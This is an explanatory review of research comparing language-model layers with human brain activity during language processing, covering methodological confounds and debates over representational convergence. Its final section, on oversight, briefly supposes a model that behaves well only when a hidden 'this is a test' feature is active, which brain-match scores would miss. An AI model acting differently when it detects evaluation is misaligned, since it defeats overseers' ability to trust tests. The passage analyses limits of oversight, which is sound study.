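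### Scores from neighbouring moments

The most developed criticism concerns how researchers choose their test data. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the three datasets behind *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021). That influential paper compared 43 models and ranked GPT-2 XL first, with a score that reached the noise ceiling in one dataset. Idan Blank is an author of both papers.

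In that dataset, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, five patients with ECoG electrodes read 52 sentences of eight words each. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in an fMRI scanner.

Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test data while the first and third were in the training data. Neighbouring sentences came only eight seconds apart, and brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds earlier, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can therefore predict the response to the second sentence well by mixing the responses to its neighbours. This requires only inputs that are similar for neighbouring sentences, which GPT-2 XL supplies because it processes each sentence together with the ones before it.

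To see how far this alone could go, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no words, only information about which moments are close together. A passage of three sentences shows how it works. The baseline represents each sentence with three numbers:

- sentence 1: (1, ½, 0)
- sentence 2: (½, 1, ½)
- sentence 3: (0, ½, 1)

Every other passage has its own three columns, with zeros everywhere else. If sentences 1 and 3 are in the training data and evoked responses 2 and 4 units above average, the smallest weights that fit both responses are 1, 2 and 3. The prediction for sentence 2 is then ½ × 1 + 1 × 2 + ½ × 3 = 4, which is 4/3 times the neighbours' average of 3. The same factor applies to the middle sentence of every such passage, so it does not affect a correlation.

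If the researchers use contiguous splits, which hold out the whole passage, the regression has no data for these three columns. It leaves their weights at zero and predicts the same average response for every sentence, so the baseline cannot predict any differences between them.

Under shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. GPT-2 XL was never significantly better, even with ridge regression. The team then measured how much of the variance that GPT-2 XL explains the baseline explains too:

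Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_GPT-2

If GPT-2 XL explains 10% of the variance, the baseline 12%, and the two together 14%, then GPT-2 XL adds only 2 points to the baseline. The other 8 of its 10 points overlap with the baseline, so Ω is 80%. The table gives the results for this baseline and a second one built from position and word rate.

| Result from Hadidi and colleagues | Passages (fMRI) | Sentences (ECoG) | Stories (fMRI) |
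|---|---|---|---|
| Ω for the timing baseline, shuffled splits | over 80% | over 50% | nearly 100% |
| Correlation between the layers' scores under shuffled and contiguous splits | −0.60 to −0.86 | 0.52 to 0.61 | −0.65 to 0.46 |
| Ω for position and word rate, contiguous splits | over 85% (with static embeddings) | over 80% | nearly 100% |

The second row of the table matters most for the hierarchy match. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored best under shuffled splits, and the middle layers scored best under contiguous splits. The ranges in the table come from three methods of combining the embeddings of several words into one. In the story data, the layer ranking reversed with two of the three methods. In the ECoG data, the ranking kept its general shape, although the best layers moved from the later middle layers to the earlier middle layers.

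*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports similar reversals, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments that make up the passage data. As in the podcast study, neighbouring layers are not independent, so the p-values for these correlations are too low. Still, the choice of split can clearly change which layers look most like the brain.

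A high Ω does not mean the shared variance is noise. Sentences from one passage also share a topic and vocabulary, so the timing baseline probably captures some real similarity in language. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and say these datasets cannot separate that similarity from the effect of timing. They argue that researchers can learn almost nothing about how people process language from a score that a wordless baseline can reach.

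### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits stop information leaking between neighbouring moments, but a regression can still use other simple regularities. Hadidi and colleagues' second baseline encodes little more than position in the text and the number of words. For the passages, it contains each sentence's position and word count; for the ECoG sentences, each word's position; and for the stories, the time since the beginning, up to a limit, and the number of words per scan.

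For the passage data, this baseline also included static GloVe embeddings. With contiguous splits, adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data, 4.7% of electrodes, and no brain regions in the story data.

These features also explain why untrained transformers, whose parameters are still random, predicted brain activity fairly well in 2021. Some researchers concluded from that result that the transformer's design is itself brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate account for more than 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explains.

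Feghhi and colleagues show how a random network can carry information about sentence length and word position. One step in each layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average. When researchers add up the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, the positive averages add up too, so the total reflects the sentence's length. GPT-2 also adds a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, which makes position available before any training.

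It is not always clear whether position is a confound or part of language processing. In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises during a sentence. The researchers who collected the data interpreted this rise as the construction of meaning, but a baseline that counts words would also predict it.

Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports a similarly ambiguous result. The correlations between models and fMRI responses persisted when he reduced the number of dimensions and when he used new measures of similarity, and they were specific to models trained on human language. But they also depended on positional encoding, the component that gives a transformer information about word order. Removing it takes away part of what makes a sentence meaningful, but also the position signal that Hadidi and colleagues warn about.

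In Raugel and colleagues' MEG study, untrained models did not show the order of layers, which is a good reply to the view that the match is superficial. An untrained model can already carry information about position and word rate, so it should show the order if these were enough to produce it. Position and word rate can raise every layer's score, but the order depends on when each score peaks, and that seems to require training.

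### How far the criticism reaches

In his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study, called a preprint of their paper "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps, but worried that readers would apply its conclusions to studies that had avoided those missteps.

In a spot check, he found that Caucheteux and colleagues state in their papers that they use contiguous splits, and that Huth's group typically tests on a separate story. All of Nastase's work with Hasson's group, including the podcast study, also used contiguous splits. He described this as a biased selection, drawn from papers he knew, but Hadidi and colleagues' own count supports him. They reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one, by Mischler and colleagues.

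The published paper is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's title said that illusions of alignment "emerge" from fragile methods, whereas the published title says that spurious alignment "can emerge". The published text also states that the paper is not a blanket critique of the field.

The leak therefore does not explain the order in Goldstein and colleagues' podcast data. A few outlying layers do not explain it either, since rank correlations, which limit the influence of outliers, are also high (0.80 to 0.96) in the three regions that show the order.

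Mischler and colleagues' results are less secure. Nastase expects shuffling to do less damage in ECoG, because its signals are less similar from one moment to the next than fMRI signals. The re-analysis partly supports this, since the timing baseline accounted for less in the ECoG data and the ranking of layers did not reverse. But the best layers did shift, and several comparisons between models failed under contiguous splits. Once Hadidi and colleagues left out static embeddings, models that predict the next word better no longer had higher brain scores in the three datasets. Mischler and colleagues' main findings, such as the link between test results and brain scores, are also comparisons between models, so they need to be tested again with contiguous splits, which Hadidi and colleagues recommend.

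The three datasets are small, which puts GPT-2 XL at a disadvantage. They contain 627 sentences, 416 words and 1,317 scans, while each GPT-2 XL embedding has 1,600 numbers. Even with a penalty on large weights, a regression on that many numbers can overfit more easily than one on a handful of simple features. GPT-2 XL also explains almost no variance in the story data. Ω divides by that variance, so the "nearly 100%" figure is unstable.

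Hadidi and colleagues also looked only at brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Nastase points out that this favours areas where activity is uniformly high during sentences, whereas an encoding model needs activity that varies between sentences.

Nastase, however, cites a 2022 study by Caucheteux and King that found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in larger datasets, with fMRI recordings of 100 people and MEG recordings of 95. Hadidi and colleagues agree that results from other datasets are mixed but lean positive. Their criticism therefore seriously weakens the 2021 paper and studies that copied its methods, but it weakens the evidence for a shared order much less.

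### Traces of earlier words

*Reassessing prediction in the brain*, by Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, is a separate re-analysis of the podcast recordings, combined with MEG recordings of people listening to about ten hours of stories. It examines whether brain activity before a word begins reflects a prediction of that word.

They confirmed that a word's embedding predicts brain activity up to a second before the word begins, even after removing from each embedding everything that could be predicted from the embeddings of the eight previous words. They then took the regression that fits activity about 300 milliseconds after a word begins, when encoding is strongest, and applied it to earlier moments. If the brain had activated the word in advance, the same regression should work at those moments too. It worked only in a narrow window just before the word, so advance activation could explain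 at most 400 milliseconds of the earlier signal.

The team also adapted Caucheteux and colleagues' test of long-range forecasts. Adding the embedding of the next word improved the predictions of brain activity only once the listener had heard that word, about 250 milliseconds later. Adding the embeddings of previous words did improve them. This weakens the evidence for the hierarchy of forecasts that Caucheteux and colleagues found with fMRI, which can blur neighbouring words together.

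The lasting trace of earlier words supports the suspicion that early layers peak early in the podcast study because they mostly encode the preceding word. But such traces cannot fully explain the activity before a word, because most of it remained when the team removed the influence of the eight previous words. Some of it may come from the speech itself. Azizpour and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schönmann and colleagues, who found similar patterns when they used embeddings to predict the sound of the recording instead of brain activity.

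### No clear order in three languages

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, by Yang, He and colleagues, reports the most direct failure to find the hierarchy match. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to a roughly 90-minute audiobook of *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. They divided the brain into 416 regions, 400 in the cortex and 16 below it, and held out one of the nine scanner runs at a time, which is a contiguous split.

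Their main model was mBERT, a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT. For every pair of layers, they counted the regions where the two layers' brain scores differed significantly. For most pairs, the scores did not differ significantly in most regions, although the embeddings changed steadily with depth.

The best layer for each region followed no consistent sequence either. Early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English, and in visual areas at the back of the brain for French. When the team resampled the participants within a language, the best layer stayed the same in about 90% of regions, so unstable rankings alone don't explain the lack of a sequence.

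Context improved predictions less than one would expect if contextual processing were the main reason for the match. FastText's static embeddings predicted brain activity as well as mBERT or better in all three languages. But the two models also differ in training and vocabulary, so a cleaner comparison in English used mBERT's own initial, static embeddings and its last layer. The last layer explained additional variance in 46 of the 416 regions, and the static embeddings did so in none. Context therefore adds something, but those 46 regions did not match the areas known for integrating context.

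The conflict with the ECoG and MEG results has several possible explanations, some of which carry more weight than others.

- **Short context.** The contextual models received one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average. In both the MEG study and Mischler and colleagues' study, much of the effect needed a context of about 50 words or tokens. The setup may have removed much of what produces the order.
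- **Two-way models.** BERT also reads the words after a given word, and such models showed the order much less clearly in the MEG study. Yang, He and colleagues therefore also tried GPT-2 and Mistral, which read only forwards, on the English data. GPT-2 showed as little difference between layers as mBERT. Mistral, which is far larger, showed more, but only in limited areas and without a progression from early to late ones. The direction of reading is thus unlikely to be the whole explanation.
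- **Slow recordings.** The scanner took one image every two seconds, whereas the order in the podcast study unfolds within about half a second. An fMRI study can hardly confirm or refute an order on that scale. But slowness is a weaker excuse for the absence of an order across places, which fMRI should be able to detect.
- **Averaging over regions.** Each of the 400 cortical regions contains many voxels. If neighbouring voxels prefer different layers, the average will hide it.
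- **Weak scores.** The highest average score for any brain network was 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.14% of the variance before any correction for noise. Differences between layers are hard to detect when every layer explains so little.

The simple confounds might also hide a hierarchy. The highest scores were in primary auditory cortex, although the models processed only text. Activity there depends on the sound of speech, so the embeddings may have predicted it partly from the rate at which words were spoken. Every layer and every static embedding can encode that rate. If it accounted for much of the score, the layers would look alike even if they differed in every other way.

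Yang, He and colleagues conclude only that there is no simple one-to-one map from layers to brain regions, and their data support this well. There could still be an order in time within a single region. They also suggest that the scores depend largely on information about words and their meanings that a model preserves from layer to layer. If so, a brain and a model can share much of their content without reaching it by the same steps.

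### Is there one hierarchy in the brain to match?

A match between the hierarchies also requires a hierarchy in the brain. The large-scale sequence from auditory cortex to areas that integrate information across whole stories is well established, but the evidence for a hierarchy within the language network is much less clear.

Blank and Fedorenko found no difference between the temporal receptive windows of the frontal and temporal language regions, and they conclude that the language network as a whole is one stage in a wider hierarchy. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* likewise places the process of connecting sentences into a coherent text outside this network. If so, a model's layers could match the steps from hearing to language to narrative, but there would be no sequence of language regions for them to match. Part of the trend that Mischler and colleagues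 found with distance from auditory cortex might then come from the single step from auditory to language areas.

Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Neural populations in the language network*, reached a different conclusion with electrodes inside the skull. Fedorenko is a co-author of this study too. Six patients read sentences, lists of unconnected words, sentences with nonsense words in place of the content words, and lists of nonsense words, always eight items at a time. The researchers sorted 177 electrodes by how their activity changed over time and found three types:

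| Share of electrodes | Activity during a sentence | Estimated window |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | rises slowly over all eight words | about 6 words |
| 38% | rises quickly, then levels off after about three words | about 4 words |
| 10% | follows each word separately | about 1 word |

To estimate the windows, they treated the words as a series of pulses and smoothed them over spans of different lengths. A short span leaves a bump for every word, while a long one produces a gradual rise. For each electrode, they chose the span whose curve best matched the recording. The sentences were eight words long, so this method could not detect windows much longer than that, and the longest estimates may be too low.

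In a second group of 16 patients, who saw only sentences and lists of nonsense words, the types with the longest and shortest windows reappeared, but the middle type did not reappear reliably. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between short and long windows than for exactly three types.

Electrodes with one-word windows were mostly towards the back of the temporal lobe. The other two types were mixed together across the temporal and frontal language areas. Windows tended to lengthen slightly from back to front, but some electrodes at the back had long windows and some at the front had short ones.

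This arrangement can explain why Blank and Fedorenko found no differences. They compared whole regions, and even a single fMRI voxel contains a million or more neurons. If every region contains a similar mixture of short and long windows, the regions will look alike on average. The language network can therefore have several timescales without having them in separate places.

This makes a hierarchy match over time more plausible than one over regions, but it also makes an order over time harder to interpret. Goldstein and colleagues averaged results across all the electrodes in each region. If some sites in the inferior frontal gyrus respond early and fit early layers, while others respond late and fit late layers, the average could show an orderly sequence that doesn't occur at any single site. They still found an overall effect with a mixed model that gave each electrode its own slope,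 which counts against this explanation. But even one electrode picks up many neurons, so the recordings cannot show whether one group of cells passes through a series of states or neighbouring groups are active one after another. Only the first would closely resemble an embedding passing through a model's layers.

The study also found that estimated windows spanned about the same number of words whether the words appeared every 450 or every 700 milliseconds, although only three patients saw each speed. If window length depends on the number of words rather than on time, a lag in milliseconds is a poor proxy for it.

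Linguistic levels may be mixed at an even finer scale. Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, analysed recordings from two patients with ALS, which destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The patients attempted to say about 20,000 sentences while eight grids, each 3.2 millimetres wide with 64 electrodes, recorded from the motor cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus. Most patches carried information about sounds, syllables and words together, although the researchers had expected to find speech sounds in some patches and words in others.

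On average, 9.3 of the ten electrodes that best encoded one level in a grid were also among the ten best for the other two levels. If the three lists were independent, they would share about 0.2 electrodes. Separate clusters of cells for sounds and words would not produce this pattern. But the overlap may exaggerate the mixing. Electrodes that record more clearly will rank higher on every list, and a word largely determines its sounds, so an electrode whose signal tracks one will partly predict the other.

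Information about words lasted about a second longer than information about speech sounds, which again suggests that the levels are ordered more in time than across the cortex. However, the data come from two people producing speech, and the strongest signals were in the motor cortex. The grids in the inferior frontal gyrus, where the podcast study found its main result, carried much less information about each of the three levels. It is therefore uncertain how far the finding applies to listeners.

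### A stricter test from vision

A related problem in vision research is that very different models can have equally good brain scores. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. For many brain regions, several models practically tied for the best score, although they differed in design, training data and task. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better.

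The researchers then added a second requirement. A visual region resembles some regions more than others, and a model of that region should reproduce this whole pattern. To find the pattern for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, they compared one person's V1 with every visual region in another person's brain. They then compared a model layer with those same regions and correlated the two lists of scores.

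Suppose V1 in one brain predicts four regions of another brain, starting with V1, with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Layer A of a model predicts the same regions with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and layer B with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. Both layers score 0.6 on V1, so an ordinary comparison cannot distinguish them. But the correlation with the brain's pattern of scores is almost 1 for A and only about 0.3 for B, because B predicts all four regions about equally well.

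The patterns were very consistent from person to person, and every model fell short of that consistency. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models from Meta, had the highest brain scores overall but reproduced the patterns of most regions poorly. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to be at or near the top on both measures, few models remained for most regions.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because two human brains have the same anatomy, and blood flow blurs the signals of neighbouring regions in both. These similarities could make their patterns agree for reasons unrelated to vision. The team did check the patterns against a map of nerve fibres from 1,065 other people, and found better-than-chance agreement for six regions but not for the rest.

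Höfling and colleagues suggest that both brains and models pick up strong regularities in natural scenes, and that moderate scores may mostly reflect these shared regularities. Text also has regularities, such as which words are frequent and which occur together. A language model that captures them could predict much of the brain's response without processing a sentence the way a listener does. Höfling and colleagues therefore distinguish a model that is useful for predicting brain activity from one that explains how the brain works, and argue that claiming a model does the latter requires stronger evidence.

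The hierarchy match provides some such evidence, because it concerns the relation between layers rather than a single score. But it only requires later layers to best predict higher brain regions, which is a much looser requirement than matching a full pattern of scores across regions. Some of the fMRI results suggest that language models would have difficulty meeting the stricter requirement. In Jain and Huth's study, the three layers predicted most voxels about equally well. In the three-language study, the relative scores of the large brain networks hardly changed from one layer of mBERT to the next, so no layer stood out as a model of a particular stage. To apply the stricter test to language, researchers would use one listener's inferior frontal gyrus to predict every area of another listener's brain, then look for a layer with the same pattern of scores.

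## The argument from a shared hierarchy to easier oversight

Suppose the match is real, and a language model's layers do correspond to stages of human comprehension. This might still not help anyone to supervise the model. The hopeful view needs an argument in four steps:

1. Learners that become good at representing the world come to represent it in similar ways, even when their designs and training differ.
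2. Human brains are among these learners.
3. The concepts of a capable model therefore resemble human concepts.
4. People can therefore find those concepts, describe them and check how the model uses them.

The hierarchy match is relevant to the middle step of the argument. Two systems that build up meaning in the same order seem more likely to arrive at the same concepts than two systems whose activity is merely correlated. A shared order might also help an overseer choose which layers to search.

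### Where the argument comes from

The idea that learners converge has two well-known versions. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI-safety researcher John Wentworth, holds that the world can be described by a limited number of useful summaries, which almost any capable learner will find. For example, temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a gas behaves, without the position of every molecule, so a physicist and a machine should both arrive at something like temperature. On this view, learners agree because of how the world is structured, whatever they are made of.

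Huh and colleagues proposed the other version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one reality, and that networks converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as they grow and improve. One proposed reason is that each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, leaving few for a system that can do many tasks. Huh and colleagues mention similarity to brains only briefly, as further support.

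Contributors to AI-safety forums have extended the argument to oversight by connecting brain similarity to "ontology identification", the problem of finding where an AI's internal model of the world represents the things people care about. If human and machine representations overlap heavily, these things may be fairly easy to find in the model. Other contributors reply that a model could represent human values without acting on them, and that it could have all the human concepts plus many others.

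In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a research roadmap, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest that studying the brain could help engineers build "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". But the roadmap relies little on models becoming brain-like by themselves. Only two of its seven proposals carry the label "assurance", its term for oversight: building better cognitive architectures, and using neuroscience methods to examine how AI systems work internally. It lists training on brain data under other aims, getting a system to do what people mean and making it robust to unfamiliar inputs.

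### Do capable models converge?

Huh and colleagues tested for convergence by comparing which items vision and language models represent as similar. Given 1,000 captioned photographs, their method finds the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly to each photograph, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 10/999, or 1%. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grows as models become more capable.

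Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items. A common one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of items in each model and compares the two tables. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways such scores can rise without any real convergence. Models that use more numbers per item get higher CKA scores by chance, roughly in proportion to that count divided by the number of items. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score because they have more pairs.

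Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items of one model, so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, and repeating the whole analysis many times. This gives a threshold c that chance rarely exceeds, and the calibrated score is

s_cal = (s − c) / (1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

For example, with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.25, the corrected score is only 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07. After this correction, global similarity no longer grew much with model size, but neighbour overlap still did. The team concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

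Two later papers dispute parts of this. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model. Models increasingly agreed on these links too, suggesting they share some global structure, but the agreement weakened as the team required the links' lengths to match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also showed that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, and that global similarity still grew with the size of the language model when they compared fixed layers instead. They consider global convergence an open question.

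The overlap also depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but with 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%. The overlap falls sharply on large sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer scale of the comparison. Models thus agree more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions, but an overseer may need a fine distinction, such as the difference between a mistake and a lie.

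Language models are also a poor test of natural abstraction, because they learn from text that people wrote and could have picked up human concepts from it. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a better test because it learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the trained network's activity. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for convergence, though there are far fewer ways to describe a chess position than to describe the world.

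In a different chess program, human concepts were harder to detect in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activity of four layers. The best classifiers were 80 to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65% by layer 15, not far above guessing. Accuracy also dropped when the team tested the classifiers on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions.

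Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. A milder explanation is that late layers mainly prepare the choice of a move, so a concept that earlier layers have already used may become harder to detect. In either case, deeper layers are not always closer to human abstractions, so a shared order is less useful for locating them.

### Are brains among the converging learners?

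If models converge with one another and with brains, better models should match brains better. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alignment between Brains and AI* on 594 vision models and 36 language models. They gave the vision models photographs and the language models a caption of each photograph, then used CKA to compare each model with fMRI recordings of four people looking at the same photographs. Each model's score was its average similarity over the best-matching 5% of 180 brain regions.

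Models with better benchmark results also matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The relation was closer to a logarithmic curve than to a straight line, which Shen and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) links this to convergence among models, reporting that better-performing vision models were more similar both to each other and to human brain activity.

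However, the people in the scanner were looking at photographs, not listening to or reading language. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, states in its revised abstract that the language results "reflect visual-semantic alignment". The study therefore cannot show that models and brains process speech in the same order. In one respect its evidence for shared concepts is stronger than that of the listening studies, because word rate and position in a story can't explain a match between a caption and someone's response to a photograph. The match presumably comes from the content of the scene.

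Model size also accounts for part of the correlation. Shen and colleagues' conference slides, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, give correlations of 0.54 for language and 0.31 for vision once model size is held constant. The relation is still clear, but performance then accounts for about 29% of the remaining variation among language models, compared with 79% before the correction. Many of the 36 models also belong to the same few families, such as Llama and Qwen, so they are not independent cases.

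Shen and colleagues also tracked the brain match while the Pythia language models were being trained. It rose and then levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half of their maximum. They take this as a sign that brain-like representations may be a stepping stone to ability. The result is less encouraging for oversight, because a model can learn much of what it will eventually be able to do after its brain score has stopped changing, and the score provides little information about that later learning.

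López-Cardona and colleagues' review of 25 fMRI studies supports the general trend. It also reports that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, match brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. However, the review cites contrary evidence from Lin and colleagues, who found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed when they used untrained models of the same dimensions as a baseline.

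Another difficulty is that a brain and a model can match when they share only some of the information about a scene or a sentence. The match score can support the third step of the argument only if it differs between models with human-like concepts and models without them. Two small examples show how it can fail to differ.

### Rotating the features leaves the score unchanged

A model could represent each word with two numbers. The first would be 1 for animals and −1 for other things, and the second would be 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. A person could describe what each number represents in a single word.

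Now rotate this two-dimensional space by 45 degrees, replacing the numbers a (animal) and p (plural) with two mixtures:

m₁ = (p + a)/√2 and m₂ = (p − a)/√2

| Word | Animal | Plural | m₁ | m₂ | Recorded response | Prediction, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 | 2 | 0.5 |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| cup | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 | −4 | −1.5 |
| cups | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | −0.5 |

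The recorded responses are relative to their average. In the rotated version, m₁ is the same for "dog" and "cups", and m₂ is the same for "dogs" and "cup", so neither number has a natural description any more.

Ridge regression with λ = 4 gives the original features weights of 1 and 0.5, so the prediction for "dogs" is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The mixtures get weights of about 1.06 and −0.35, and the prediction for "dogs" is 1.06 × 1.41 − 0.35 × 0 = 1.5. The original features and the mixtures give the same four predictions, and they would also agree on a new word such as "horses". Both sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.91 with the recorded responses.

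This holds for any number of features. If R is a rotation, then RᵀR = I, and the weights for the rotated features XR are

(RᵀXᵀXR + λI)⁻¹RᵀXᵀy = Rᵀŵ

The predictions are then XR·Rᵀŵ = Xŵ, the same as before. The ridge penalty is also the same, because rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights (1.25 in the example). Rotation does not change CKA either, as Shen and colleagues note. If researchers first rescale each feature to the same spread, a rotation can change the ridge predictions somewhat, but this does not happen because the new features are harder to read.

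The same is true of the hierarchy match. If an engineer rotated every layer of a model by a different amount, each layer's brain score would stay the same at every lag, so the peaks would come in the same order. The model's output could also stay the same if the engineer undid each rotation before the next calculation.

The rotation preserves all the information. The animal feature is still (m₁ − m₂)/√2, and someone with a list of animals could recover it. Researchers can also search for readable directions without labels, for example with sparse autoencoders. But they have to do this work whatever the brain score is.

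### A constant feature leaves no trace

Now give the toy model a third number that represents "this is a test", and suppose that it equals 1 throughout the story. Encoding studies normally subtract each feature's average before fitting, or include an intercept, which has the same effect. For the four words, the new feature then becomes

(1, 1, 1, 1) − 1 = (0, 0, 0, 0)

A column of zeros has no relation to the recordings or to the other features, so ridge regression gives it a weight of exactly zero and the predictions stay at 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Two models that differ only in this feature get the same brain score, even if one behaves well only when the feature is active. CKA also misses such a feature, because its centring step, which Shi and colleagues write out, removes anything that is the same for every item.

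Features that are active only occasionally do little better. Suppose a feature is active for two of the podcast's 5,000 words and shifts the brain response by a full standard deviation each time. It accounts for about 2/5,000, or 0.04%, of the variance, so a model without it would predict the response almost as well.

Researchers could reduce this problem by varying the feature during the recording, for instance by telling listeners before some passages that they are about to be tested. However, the researchers would have to know in advance which concept to vary, and the human listener would need to have a comparable state. The recordings available so far come from people hearing stories or looking at photographs, so they are informative only about concepts that vary in that material.

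### Would a brain-like model be readable?

Even if a model had the same concepts as a human brain, an overseer would still need a way to read them, and neuroscientists cannot do this for the brain itself. They can say that a region responds more to sentences than to lists of words, or predict part of its activity from a model's embeddings. But they cannot look at a recording and list the concepts a person is using, let alone the person's aims.

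The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the roadmap's authors, is optimistic that neuroscience can help to verify AI systems. But it concedes that many of the aspects of cognition that matter most for safety are "poorly characterized", including how people balance competing rewards and how they simulate other minds. Matching part of a model to a brain area doesn't explain the model if nobody knows what that area represents. Toneva and Wehbe ran into this limit when they used brain regions to interpret language models.

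In practice, it may be easier to transfer knowledge from language models to the brain than the other way around. Researchers can record every number inside a language model, change any of them and rerun the same sentence as often as they like, which they cannot do with a person. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose also using interpretability methods developed for AI in neuroscience, hoping that each field will improve the other.

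People supervise each other by talking, observing behaviour, checking results and knowing what others tend to want. None of this requires reading a brain, and people with very similar brains still deceive each other. Experience of supervising people might carry over to a model that behaved like a human, but a brain score does not measure behaviour. Mineault and colleagues also warn against copying the brain wholesale, because this could reproduce human biases and failures to cooperate.

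Even a complete match between the brain and model hierarchies would not be enough for oversight, because someone would still have to find each concept in the model and test its description.

### Can people learn concepts that are not human?

Similarity may not be necessary either. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

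They began with positions in which AlphaZero rated one sequence of moves clearly above others. For each position, they searched for a direction in the network's activity that was consistently more active along the better sequence than along the worse ones and that involved as few of the network's activation values as possible. They kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that examples of it helped another AI program play similar positions better, and novel, meaning that it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

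In one example, most players would use a rook to keep attacking the weakened enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to start slowly regrouping on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but write that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying.

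In Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles, and then tried new ones. The share of puzzles on which they found AlphaZero's move rose for the four players from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. These percentages would fit 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and one player improved by only one puzzle.

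The study is small, and some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final test. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) calls the human study preliminary in its abstract on the Oxford group's page. The players were also exceptional, whereas an overseer may know much less about a subject than the model. Still, all four players improved, and the method used no brain data.

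The result also gives some reason to doubt that people must be able to describe a concept in words. The researchers could locate these concepts, and the players became better at predicting the program's moves in new positions, even though nobody had a short and accurate description of the concepts. An overseer may be able to learn from examples alone for some purposes, such as predicting what a system will do next. Explaining a concept to a regulator or a court would be much harder without words for it.

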